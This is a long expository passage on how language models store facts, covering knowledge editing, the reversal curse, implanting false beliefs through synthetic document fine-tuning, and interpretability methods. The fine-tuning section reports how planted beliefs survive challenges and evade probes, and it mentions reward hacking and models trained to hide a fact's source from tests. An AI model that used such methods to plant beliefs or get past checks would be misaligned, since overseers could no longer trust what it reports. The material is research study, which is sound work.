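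ROME's edits nearly always succeeded except at the last layer, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But the results were similar with other editing methods and other measures of success. The team also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where you would expect location to matter more. In all these variants, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

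Hase and colleagues hypothesise that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The residual stream makes this plausible because every layer adds to the same vector. Suppose layers 16 to 20 normally add 5 units in favour of "Paris". An edit that adds 20 units in favour of "Rome" at layer 6 can outweigh them, even if layer 6 played no part in recalling Paris. The edit would succeed without removing the weights that favour Paris.

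The result means that changing an answer by editing a matrix doesn't prove the matrix held the original fact. Facts could still have specific locations. Hase and colleagues still think tracing is a good way to find which activations carry a fact, which is a different question from where best to edit the model. They studied only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

An edit can be easier to locate than a fact learned in ordinary training. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how ROME's rank-one change leaves traces in the matrix that can reveal the edited layer and the relation the edit concerned. Ordinary training adds a fact through many small updates to all the model's matrices, so it probably wouldn't leave such clear traces.

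### Consequences that don't follow

Someone who comes to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also believe that Rome has a famous iron tower and that Paris no longer does. Researchers call these related changes ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark for them and found that the leading editing methods often failed to update related facts consistently.

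*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the benchmark's tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. After the edit, the model should give the new sibling's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does. It should also name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson" or of the founder of Paisley Park Records, both of which refer to Prince. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

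A LessWrong post, *But is it really in Rome?*, reports informal tests of ROME on GPT-2 and GPT-J. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum". It completed the same sentence about Paris with "Eiffel Tower", and in one case the generated text then placed the tower in Rome. An edit that changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French worked whenever his name was in the prompt, but the model gave the mother tongue of "the founder of Amazon" as Spanish. An edit about where cheese comes from affected some English names of cheeses but not "fromage".

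ROME's formula suggests why. The edit has an effect only when a prompt produces a key k for which (C⁻¹k*)·k is large enough, and k* comes from the model's activity at the words "Eiffel Tower". The phrase "the famous tower in Rome" produces a different key, so the edit doesn't change the model's output.

Questions that chain two facts are difficult even when they include the subject's name. If a model has been edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it has to arrive at "Rome" and then look up a fact about Rome to say which language people speak in the tower's city. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) attributes some of ROME's failures to "hopping too late", where the model reaches the new city after the layers that could look up facts about it. Writing the edit into several layers improved accuracy on such questions by 15.5 percentage points,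 a relative improvement of 96%, which implies that accuracy rose from about 16% to about 32%.

Fine-tuning has a similar weakness. According to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), it stores the intermediate fact as an answer to give, not as an entity that the next step can use. Three fine-tuned models scored about 0.3 on chained questions. The paper's method did better on the same chains than unedited models using what they already knew. A transformer's weights can therefore hold a new fact in a form that supports further reasoning, but common methods of inserting facts don't produce that form.

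When an edit fails to produce the expected ripple effects, that is mainly evidence about the edit and only secondarily about how the model stored the original fact, because a clumsy edit could damage one part of a well-organised store. Still, the model gives the old answer when asked about the fact in a different way, which suggests that it had several separate ways of linking the tower to Paris and that ROME changed only some of them. In a database, by contrast, changing one row would change the answer to every query that used it.

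The benchmarks may also be too strict, because a false fact doesn't determine what else would be true. Siblings usually share a mother, so giving Prince a new sibling arguably should affect what the model says about somebody's mother. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, someone may have moved it or built it there.

### The reversal curse

ROME's edits work in one direction only, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, and ordinary fine-tuning has the same limitation. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* by training GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly after this training.

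| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model had not learned even a weak link in the other direction. Given the description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. The result was the same with larger datasets, other models and extra facts that appeared in both orders.

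Real facts show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. Still, base models from the Llama family, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

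The models have the logic needed to reverse a fact. If the prompt contains "A is B", a model can easily answer a question that starts from B. It fails only when it has to recall the fact from its weights.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence isn't always a valid inference. For example, "Fido is a dog" doesn't imply "A dog is Fido". Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by using descriptions meant to fit only one person.

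Researchers have since found ways to reduce the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data for a model with a billion parameters and raised its success on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. But a model that answers in both directions may not store them as a single fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in. These methods helped only when the training made the model predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Probes and measurements of distance between activations suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries.

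This is strong evidence that training on a sentence does not store the proposition it expresses in the weights. A proposition about Daphne Barrington and her film is equally about both, so a model that had stored it should be able to recall it when given either one. The models seem to have learned something more like a rule for what to produce after her name.

It is weaker evidence against belief in general. People also find some things, such as foreign vocabulary, easier to recall in one direction. A model asked "Is Mary Lee Pfeiffer Tom Cruise's mother?" has both names in the prompt and could answer correctly using the direction it learned. On Schwitzgebel's account, the model would have some of the dispositions that go with the belief and lack others. Even so, a person who had read 30 versions of the sentence about Barrington would usually do better than chance when asked who directed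 the film.

### Training on documents from a false world

If models learn facts one direction at a time, a thorough way to implant a fact is to supply text that presents it from every angle. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) does roughly this. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it in *Believe It or Not* to study how deeply models believe implanted facts.

One of their false facts was that people should bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They first wrote several paragraphs describing a world where this was true, including background, supporting arguments and consequences. A language model then turned the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages, and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, helped stop the model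 from bringing up cake temperatures in unrelated conversations.

They define the depth of a belief by how closely it behaves like knowledge from ordinary training, and they measure it in three ways.

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. The researchers asked for the code for a smart oven, for safety rules in a commercial bakery, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
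- **Robustness** is whether the belief survives a challenge. In one test, a prompt told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. In others, the model had to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, or defend it over four turns against another model.
- **Internal similarity** is whether the model's activations on the false statement resemble its activations on true ones, as judged by linear probes.

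Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with the most persuasive of 20 system prompts and with AlphaEdit, a newer method of direct editing. Both SDF and prompting did well on generality, except on the least plausible facts. When challenged, the prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the SDF models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the challenger. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the rest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because the method required the researchers to cut each detailed story into single sentences.

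Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers used SDF on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case it stated that 350°F is the common advice, compared the two temperatures and still answered 450°F.

### Which facts took hold

The team implanted 24 facts of four kinds, which differed in how much the model already knew against them.

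| Kind of fact | Example | Result of SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Robust, and no probe could tell it from a true fact |
| Event the training data covers | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Robust, and three of five passed the strictest probe |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly robust, but the strictest probe usually detected it |
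| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge, and probes detected it |

The strictest probe was adversarial. An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the implanted facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false. It did the same for most facts that came only from a prompt, though prompted models soon abandoned those facts when challenged. A model can therefore score well on an ordinary truth probe even when its belief is shallow.

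For the adversarial test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on all but one of these 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The probe could use any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths, and training found one that worked for most of them.

Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference isn't the same as disbelief. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and partly on features for how normal a text seems. Synthetic documents contain more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have been detecting the style of the documents. The link to hypotheticals is harder to dismiss, because a person who treats a claim as hypothetical doesn't believe it.

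False claims about events after the model's training data ends were also easy cases. Nothing in that data contradicted them, and the model often favoured the false version before it was trained on it. These results are therefore better evidence that training can fill a gap than that it can replace a belief.

The model trained on the inverse cube law used this false law when solving physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It therefore did not fit either description neatly. Training on thousands of documents had changed how the model solved problems without removing what it had already learned about gravity.

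### What later experiments found

SDF may be less dependable than these results imply. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found in its early experiments that models reliably stated the implanted belief when asked but often failed to act on it in other tasks. This may be partly because it used fewer documents, about 4,600 for each set of beliefs.

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task. Training a model to do this can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether implanting beliefs about reward hacking would prevent this wider misbehavior, and found that it did not. The study adapted Slocum and colleagues' tests and also checked how the model judged its own reward hacking.

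Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe whatever a user put in a special part of the prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing before each document the fact it assumed. They then tested the model on facts absent from the training data and counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

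When challenged, this model gave up its beliefs more readily than models that had learned a single fact through SDF. But its activations showed little sign of doubt. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates activations into words, and found that terms such as "false" and "incorrect" came up about as rarely for the false facts as for true ones. In the original model, these terms came up much more often for the same false facts.

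In the experiment, models trained on a single false fact with ordinary SDF also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river, while the new model kept most of this ability. Implanting one false fact can evidently impair a model's judgment about unrelated subjects.

### Depth instead of presence or absence

Depth of belief describes several of these cases better than a yes-or-no verdict. The model that uses the inverse cube law and also rejects it neither simply believes the law nor simply disbelieves it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models have "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs. If so, measuring those tendencies makes more sense than arguing about whether a model believes something. This also fits dispositionalism, which allows for in-between cases.

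Depth, however, has several dimensions. Prompted models scored well on generality and on ordinary truth probes but badly on robustness, so whether their beliefs count as deep depends on which test matters most. A separate score for each test would be more informative than a single number or a yes-or-no answer. Depth also differs from credence, the probability someone assigns to a claim. A person can assign a 50% probability to a coin landing heads and be unshakeably convinced that this probability is right.

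Some of the test results can also be explained in other ways. The synthetic documents describe many consequences of the false fact, so a model that applies it to bakery safety may be repeating those documents instead of inferring the consequence. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were a major reason the facts generalised so well. A fairer test of generality would use consequences that appear in none of the documents.

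Robustness alone is an odd measure of belief, because a reasonable believer gives up a false belief when shown good evidence. A model that defends the implanted 450°F claim against every argument could be dogmatic, or just bad at revising anything. It is more useful to compare how the model defends the implanted claim with how it defends something true that it learned in ordinary training. The two should be about equally hard to dislodge.

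Developers can also train a model to pass the tests. In a further training stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt, and its measured belief rate rose. They warn that this makes the measure harder to trust, since the model may only have learned not to mention the fact's source.

The three tests don't cover use, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. The probes show that an implanted fact resembles a true one in the activations, but nobody in these experiments altered that internal state to see whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

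The depth of a belief is also weak evidence of where it is stored. Sutradhar and Roger's model can act on a false fact that appeared in none of its training documents, because the prompt states the fact and the weights contain only a general habit of treating such facts as known. An investigator who searched those weights for the fact would not find it, even if the model passed most of the tests.

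## Reading the weights through neurons, circuits and parameter components

Editing a model's weights can change an answer without revealing how the model produced the original one. To find out, several groups have tried to break the network into parts and trace a fact from the words that trigger its recall to the answer that depends on it. They disagree about which parts to examine. Some train a stand-in for the model and study its features, some split the weight matrices into small pieces, and in 2026 a few returned to single neurons, which most of the field had abandoned.

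### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published traces of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, answers particular prompts. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer is Austin, because Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas. But a model could give this answer without using either fact if it had learned from its training text to associate "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

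A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one layer, but not what made them active. The team therefore trained a related network, a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the outputs of the feed-forward layers from that point on. To trace a prompt, the researchers replaced Claude's feed-forward layers with these features. They kept the attention weightings that Claude had computed for the prompt and added an error term wherever the prediction was off, so the final output stayed the same.

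In this version of the model, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting the word "Austin" receives 1.5 from features for Texas, 1 from features for naming a capital, 0.5 directly from features for Dallas, and 1 from error terms. The error terms are unexplained, so the graph accounts for three quarters of that feature's input.

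The real graph had the same outline. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly. Claude seems to have used the two facts and the simple association at the same time.

The graph describes a stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. The researchers tested it by changing Claude's own activations. They turned down the features for Texas and added the features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento". When they added features for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered "Constantinople". Templeton and colleagues had already shown, by switching features off, that Claude 3 Sonnet relied on a feature for California in a similar question. The swap shows more specifically that the later step finds the capital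 of whichever place it receives.

This is good evidence that a fact from ordinary training can meet the use criterion, because Claude reasoned from the result of one fact. Models often fail to do this with facts that researchers insert using ROME.

The graph shows less about the fact itself. The active Texas features are part of an occurrent state. If Claude has a standing belief that Dallas is in Texas, it must lie in whatever connects the Dallas features to the Texas features, and a connection doesn't specify how the city and the state are related. An investigator could test whether the model has the relation or only an association by using a city with a misleading name, such as the larger of the two Kansas Cities, which is in Missouri. A model that relied on association alone should activate its Kansas features and answer "Topeka".

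### A planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

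When researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote one that ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The words leading up to the ending also changed, so the early features guided the whole line.

A planned word is closer to an intention than a belief, and it would appear in Chalmers's thought log as a goal. The result still weakens the argument that a model trained to predict the next token can't represent anything beyond that token.

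### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even for those, they said they had captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Some of the rest is in the error terms. The graphs also take the attention weightings as given, so they can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why an attention head attended to that word.

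Each graph also covers a single prompt. A graph with a "Texas" step is evidence about how Claude answered one question, and an investigator would need many more graphs to learn how Claude generally uses the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) further object that transcoders replace the network's layers with simpler functions of a different form, which makes it hard to relate transcoder features to the parameters that perform the computation. An engineer who knows the features therefore doesn't know which weights to change, and can't reliably predict how the model will behave on a different kind of text.

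### Splitting the weights into components

Bushnaq and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire or the research programme MATS, decompose the parameters directly. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices and a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C·v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each term is a column u multiplied by a row v, the same rank-one form as a ROME edit. The term takes the dot product of the input with v and adds that multiple of u to the output. The remainder Δ makes the sum equal the original matrix exactly. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method still works if the model stores its features in superposition.

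A matrix can be split in this way into endlessly many different sets of pieces, just as 10 is 7 + 3 and also 5 + 5. Training looks for a set with four properties:

- the pieces add up to the original weights;
- as few pieces as possible matter for any one input;
- any selection of pieces that includes the ones that matter gives the original output;
- each piece involves as little machinery as possible.

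*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes the method's direct predecessor, lists all of these properties except the third. That property is needed because pieces can seem to have no effect when they are cancelling each other out. If one piece adds 5 to the score for "Austin" and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it by 5.

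To test for this, the method estimates an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece on every input. It then multiplies the piece by a number between g and 1 and checks that the output stays the same. When g = 1 the piece is left unchanged, and when g = 0 it can be shrunk by any amount or removed.

The 2025 method chose these multipliers at random, which can miss combinations that change the output a lot. Suppose 200 pieces have g = 0 on some prompt, and half of them add 0.1 to the score for "Austin" while the other half subtract 0.1. With random multipliers, the score typically moves by only about 0.4. Keeping every piece that adds and removing every piece that subtracts raises it by 10. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for the most damaging multipliers during training and require the output to stay nearly the same under them. They call this adversarial parameter decomposition,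 or VPD.

### What the components have shown so far

The first methods of this kind worked on toy models. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the original method selected the components with the highest attributions for each batch of inputs, and its successor was more practical because it learned to estimate each component's importance. Researchers then applied the successor to a single layer of the smallest GPT-2. VPD was the first to decompose a whole language model, a tiny one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, is nearly 500 times larger.

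Bushnaq and colleagues found that most of the pieces were easy to interpret. In the attention layers, a single piece often spanned several heads. For example, two pieces in one layer together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The pieces also showed less feature splitting than transcoder features. The researchers traced how the model chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets, and they rewrote by hand part of the mechanism for predicting words for emotions. The edit had the effect they expected, which few methods of editing weights can guarantee.

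It is unclear how far VPD will scale. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that VPD's decompositions of larger models are uninterpretable and support only poor edits. That paper proposes a rival method meant to scale better, so its authors had a reason to look for faults. However, Bushnaq and colleagues claim success only for the small model.

In principle, a component could resemble a row in a database. If one component read "Dallas" and wrote "Texas", and mattered whenever a prompt depended on that fact, an engineer could find it, delete it and check that the rest of the model still worked. The reversal curse suggests another test. If a model can name Tom Cruise's mother and, given her name, can name her son, an investigator could check whether both answers depend on the same component. If they do, the weights hold something more like a single proposition than two separate associations.

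Nobody has found such a piece. The published cases concern grammar, brackets and emotion words, and a model with 67 million parameters has presumably learned few facts about the world. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that one must first accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy ones.

### Reading neurons directly

Both approaches require training something new before anyone can read the model's computation. Neurons are already part of the model, so if people could read them, much of this effort would be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they built a method for tracing circuits through these neurons.

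Sparse neurons could still be unreadable, and an earlier attempt to interpret neurons had mostly failed. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 explain neurons in GPT-2 XL from passages that activated them, then use each explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text. By the project's most generous measure, this worked for about 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons.

Nick Cammarata, who had started that project, now works at Goodfire. On October 15, 2026, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that he and most of the field had drawn the wrong conclusion. He claims that most neurons in modern models have one main job. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He also went back to GPT-2 XL, where he estimates that about 70% of a random sample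 of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

The word "pole" reflects a change in how models are built. A neuron with a ReLU is either at zero or positive. In most newer models, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the incoming vector h:

activation = SiLU(a·h) × (b·h)

Here a and b are two rows of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns very negative ones into almost zero. SiLU(a·h) acts as a gate, and b·h can have either sign. If a·h is 3, the gate is about 2.9, so the activation is about 5.7 when b·h is 2 and about −5.7 when b·h is −2. The layer adds the neuron's value vector in the first case and subtracts it in the second. The poles are evidently the positive and negative activations, which different kinds of input can produce.

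Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. A neuron that tracked ships when positive and tax law when negative would count as two poles with one topic each, even though the neuron as a whole tracked two unrelated topics. The 70% figure for GPT-2 XL doesn't have this problem, because that model uses an older activation function that never goes far below zero.

In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Both the models and the tests differ. OpenAI's 2023 score depended on predicting how active a neuron would be, while the new audits test whether its activity has one main theme. The re-examination of GPT-2 XL removes the difference in models but not the difference in tests. With 500 neurons, chance could shift the result by about four percentage points either way, so any serious error would come from judging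 what counts as one meaning.

### A cat, a car and a V

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. The neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah, Cammarata and others presented these as unrelated functions, and the example helped persuade researchers that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily.

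Cammarata now argues that the neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, while rounded shapes suppress it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

Cammarata explains most other apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training, and then to things related to those. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is a reasonable extension of the one before, but someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated. Another neuron mostly responded to "pr" but also to strings of seemingly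 random characters in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found they contained words with "pr".

It is easy to give a neuron "one main job" after the fact by describing the job loosely, because an inventive observer can find something in common between almost any two things. The V-shape explanation is stronger because it predicts which new images should activate the neuron and which should suppress it. The history of the "do it yourself" neuron shows how its meanings came together, but that doesn't make "iy" and "do it yourself" the same concept.

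A stronger argument comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but used newer design techniques, and 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several. This is evidence against the superposition hypothesis, which suggests that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of room. If they did, the smallest versions should have had the most mixed neurons.

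This is evidence against superposition among the neurons of an image model that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. Language models represent far more concepts, many of them very rare, and rare concepts are the ones that small networks represent in superposition in experiments. Superposition could also occur in the residual stream even if every neuron had a single meaning. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, but its residual stream has only 1,600 dimensions, so the vectors that the neurons write there must overlap.

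### The replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

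Cammarata partly concedes the point about definitions. He writes that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, activates strongly for the ship and weakly for other voyages and steam engines. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and says he included a percentage mainly because early readers wanted one.

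Nanda's other objection would hold even if every label were right. He argues that researchers may understand part of what each neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately absurd example reported by Hindustan Times, he says a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a list of what each neuron means on its own doesn't show what any of those pairs do.

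Other critics went further. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals (both reported in Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026)). Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's, since someone could name what most neurons respond to and still be unable to explain how the model proves a theorem or decides to refuse a request.

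### The companion paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion promised in the essay, appeared on November 10, 2026. The researchers studied the neurons of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped each neuron's activity by circuit, reasoning that a neuron serves the same purpose in two texts if the same earlier neurons drive it and the same later neurons use its output. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second role involving tornadoes.

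The paper replaces some of the essay's judgments with measurements. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations. But the 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, and a particular fact may come up so rarely that losing it would barely change the average.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions on new text. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, since even a description as vague as "American geography" would distinguish most passages about Colorado from random ones. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description, which undid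 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. In another, the agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult with a wrong description.

These results rebut the charge that the essay was only a hunch. They don't fully address Nanda's criticism, and Tigges and colleagues themselves say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

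### Neurons and facts

If a neuron responded only to the Golden Gate Bridge, an investigator could find that concept in the weights without training a dictionary. The neuron would stay in the same place across prompts, and different researchers would find the same one, which isn't true of many SAE features. It would represent the concept of the bridge but not a belief about where the bridge is.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how neurons help recall facts. It examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the prompt concerns either the author of the fourth Gospel or a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. This neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if we look only at what activates it, but its output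 is the same in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The neuron for "John" is readable and contributes that word to two facts, including who wrote the Gospel, but it stores neither fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable.

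An investigator can read a set of concepts here that together lead to the answer. For the Golden Gate Bridge, one might find neurons for bridges, California, the bay and San Francisco. The investigator would have to read the connections between these neurons to recover the proposition. Evidence that the model accepts the proposition would have to show that these connections produce the answer across different wordings and that later steps rely on the result, as in the Dallas experiment.

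Neurons may already help answer the narrower question of whether a model that no longer gives an answer has lost the information behind it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that other developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge, leaving much of what had produced the old answers in the weights, and the neurons helped to show how.

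## Turning activations into words

Neurons and SAE features become readable only after somebody has labelled them. Three newer methods produce words directly from an activation. The Jacobian lens lists words that the activation makes a model more likely to say, a natural language autoencoder writes a short description of it, and an activation oracle answers questions about it. The last two write whole sentences, so they could in principle state a proposition, but those sentences can be wrong even when they are fluent.

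### The Jacobian lens

An older method, the logit lens, takes the vector at a middle layer and applies the unembedding matrix to it, as if the model had already finished. It works well near the end of the network and badly earlier on, because the layers don't all represent the same thing along the same directions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For each layer ℓ they compute

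J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. The lens then reads an activation h as

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ·h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, a row of W_U·J_ℓ.

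Averaging across prompts separates directions that generally raise a word's score from those that raise it only in a particular prompt. Suppose a small push along direction A raises the score for "spider" by 3 in a text about webs and by 1 in a text about gardens. A push along direction B raises it by 4 in the first text and lowers it by 4 in the second. The averages are 2 for A and 0 for B, so the lens labels only A as "spider".

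Because the average includes effects on later tokens, the lens can show words that the model isn't about to write. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. While the model copied the sentence, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations formed by adding a small number of these directions, each with a positive strength. Typically about 25 of the directions are active at once. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, and it has readable content only from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end.

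### Replacing a spider with an ant

When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether Claude uses it to answer, the researchers measured how far the activation extended along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two numbers and left everything else unchanged. After the swap, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

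Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping out "spider" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping "8" for "6". This suggests that the "spider" swap did not change the answer directly through a trace of "8" in the direction for "spider", since both swaps should then have worked at the same depth.

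So far this resembles the experiment that replaced Texas with California, but Gurnee and colleagues also tested the same swap in prompts that asked different questions. When they replaced France with China, Claude gave China's capital, language and continent. This bears directly on the use criterion. If the swap had changed only the answer about capitals, the state could have belonged to a special mechanism for capitals. Since it changed all three answers, several later processes evidently use the same state. Behavioural tests alone can't reveal a shared state of this kind.

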